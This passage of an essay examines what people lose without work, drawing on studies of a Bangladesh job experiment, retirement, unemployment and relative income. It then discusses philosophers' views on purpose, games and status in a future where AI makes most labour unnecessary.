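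The job raised an index of well-being, which included depression, stress and self-worth, by 0.21 units. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. Workers were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed than people who got the small fee. They also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, so a wish to please the interviewers can't explain all of the gains. After the eight weeks, about 70 percent were willing to work another week without pay. More than half still chose unpaid work when the alternative was 200 taka, about the average participant's savings, for answering a brief survey.

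Hussam and colleagues looked for the reason the job helped. Workers who received a calendar of their shifts gained no more than those who didn't, and people who had been idle for more of the day gained no more than others. The clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families. This change came almost entirely from men, who ranked themselves higher in the family when they had the job and lower when they got only the cash. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases. Much of the benefit may therefore depend on a norm that men should provide for their families.

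The norm probably isn't the whole explanation, because workers felt worse with each day since their last shift, even though they still had the job. But the work was light and part-time, it lasted two months, and the people doing it had very little else to do. Only five people in each block took part, so some may have enjoyed having something their neighbors lacked.

Nobody told the workers that a machine could have counted their neighbors better, so the experiment can't show whether a job helps people who know that nobody needs them to do it. A study cited by Hussam and colleagues gives some reason to think it might. In that study, 94 percent of workers in occupations that sociologists had described as useless or alienating considered their own work meaningful.

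### Why retirement is different

Retired people have no job, but most aren't unhappy about it. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) used German surveys that follow the same people for years. People who went from a job into retirement were about as satisfied with their lives as before. Those who went from unemployment into retirement became more satisfied, by about 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale. That is about twice the gain that newlyweds report, according to Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014).

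These people had no job before or after they retired, so a lack of structure or company can't easily explain the change. Hetschko and colleagues attribute it to a norm that able-bodied adults of working age should have a job, which no longer applies once someone retires. The gain was larger for men, as one would expect if they are right.

If a social norm causes much of the harm, unemployment might hurt less when it is common. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found that unemployed people, especially men, were better off when more people in their region or household were also out of work. But later research with German and Swiss data found that becoming unemployed hurt just as much in regions where many others had no job. People in Marienthal also suffered even though almost everybody there was out of work, but they were very poor as well. People may need a recognized position,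 such as "retired", and not just other unemployed people around them.

Retired people also have a working life to look back on. How long someone is out of work matters too. Conversable Economist's *The latent benefits of work* (2026) cites research in which short spells of unemployment had little effect on well-being, while lasting unemployment made people much less happy.

In *Income or leisure?*, Chadi and Hetschko (2017) studied Germans who lost their jobs when their plant closed. They became more satisfied with their free time and family life but much less satisfied with their income. They spent more of the extra time on housework than on hobbies. Chadi and Hetschko suggest that people value having earned their income as well as being able to spend it. A basic income could therefore replace lost wages without giving people the feeling of having earned the money.

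Evidence on whether people enjoy the work itself is contradictory. Conversable Economist describes studies in which people carried beepers and recorded how they felt at random moments. They reported more happiness and energy at work than in their leisure time. Bryson and MacKerron (2017), in *Are You Happy While You Work?*, used a phone app to ask tens of thousands of people in Britain a similar question. Paid work ranked below every other activity except being ill in bed. Many people may be glad to have a job without much liking the hours they spend at it.

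### Leisure, games and purpose

John Maynard Keynes expected leisure to become humanity's main problem. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, and that people might work only 15 hours a week. He was right about income in Britain and the United States, but employees of American private firms still work about 34 hours a week on average.

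People took much of the gain as goods and services, many of which did not exist in 1930, instead of free time. Keynes also mentioned a desire to feel superior to others, which he thought might have no limit. We can't tell from his forecast whether people would cope badly with so much leisure, because most never got it. Keynes worried about this, thought most people would need some work to be content, and suggested spreading the remaining work as thinly as possible.

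The philosopher John Danaher thinks we should welcome the end of work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work is bad for many people in ways they can't fix by changing jobs, because employers control much of their time and competition forces them to accept that control. Even in Marienthal, the doctor thought that adults' health improved at first, once they stopped breathing the mill's dust.

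Danaher accepts that machines could also take over activities outside paid work that people are proud of, such as scientific discovery. His preferred answer is a life built largely around games, which the philosopher Bernard Suits defined as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but that wouldn't be an achievement. Machines that play better don't spoil the game, because the point is to do it oneself.

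In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog argue that work allows people to achieve excellence, contribute to society, belong to a community and gain recognition. People can find these things elsewhere, but most adults spend so much time at work that it is the main place to look for them. That part of the argument would be weaker if people had their whole week free.

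Contribution is the hardest of these to replace. A good amateur chess player can have excellence, company and recognition, but winning a game doesn't feed or heal anyone. Danaher can reply that contributing matters because other people have needs, and a world that has met those needs is better even if it offers fewer chances to help. That is a strong argument against keeping people needy so that others can feel useful, but the people who would have helped may still lose something.

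Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world where technology can do practically everything. Many leisure activities would seem pointless there, as well as work. Someone who gardens for the vegetables or exercises for their health could get the same result without effort, and a machine might even be better at bringing up children. Bostrom thinks that pleasure, rich experience and activities people value for their own sake would survive. People could also create purposes by adopting goals that require their own effort, or by caring that another person does something themselves.

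A daughter might want her father to teach her to swim, although a machine could do it faster. Her wish gives him a reason to teach her however good the machine becomes, and she would miss him if he weren't there. Being needed by a few people is the best answer to Restrepo's worry, because it doesn't depend on how much one contributes to output. But some people are needed mainly at work, and someone with no family and few friends could lose the most.

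### Rank when everyone has enough

People judge their incomes partly by comparison. In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), Erzo Luttmer found that Americans with the same income were less happy when their neighbors earned more. A rise in neighbors' earnings lowered happiness about as much as a similar fall in a person's own income. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (2020), by Ricardo Perez-Truglia, examined Norway, where tax records became easy to search online in 2001 and people could look up their neighbors' incomes. The happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29 percent, even though the searchable records didn't change anyone's income.

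Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) found that people in richer countries are on average more satisfied with their lives, which would be hard to explain if everyone cared only about their rank within their own country. Abundance could therefore make most people better off even if they still compare themselves with others.

People care more about how they compare with others for some goods than for others. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked people at a Harvard school whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income that put them ahead. Far fewer chose a shorter vacation that was still longer than other people's. If people took more of the gains from AI as free time, they might envy each other less.

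People would probably still find other things to compete over. European aristocrats didn't need to earn a living, but they competed fiercely over titles and places at court. After AGI, people might compete over beach houses, political influence or followers, and compute would help them get some of these.

### More than one ladder

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that people always judge themselves by comparison with others. He concluded in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that self-esteem would be most widespread where people valued many different things. For example, if 100 people are ranked only by wealth, 10 are in the top tenth. If they are instead ranked in ten pursuits, such as singing, gardening and running, and success in one is unrelated to success in another, each person has a 65 percent chance of being in the top tenth of at least one.

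People seem to care about the groups they belong to. *The Local-Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, 2012) found that respect and admiration from people they knew face to face predicted participants' happiness better than income and education did. A choir or a chess club can give its members this kind of standing whatever they own.

The calculation works only if the same people don't win everything. If compute could buy success in all ten pursuits, all ten rankings would be the same, and only 10 people would be near the top of any of them. The political theorist Michael Walzer's main concern in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) was that people who own one good, such as money, could use it to take over other areas of life. Inequality within a single area troubled him less.

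Clubs can prevent some of this with rules, as chess tournaments do by banning computer help. A rich runner could still pay for better AI coaching, but if cheap coaching is nearly as good, extra compute would make little difference. Rules are harder to enforce in writing or music, where nobody can easily check who did the work.

The visibility of wealth also matters. In 2014 Norway began telling people the names of anyone who had looked up their tax records. The records remained public, but most people stopped checking once their neighbors could find out. A society could similarly choose not to publish rankings of how much compute each person controls, though some signs of wealth, such as a beachfront home, would still be visible.

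Earning status in separate communities would do more for people's self-respect than for their power. A respected choir leader may not mind that someone else owns a thousand times as much compute. But if that owner can also decide what the town builds and which laws pass, the leader's standing in the choir gives them no way to challenge those decisions.
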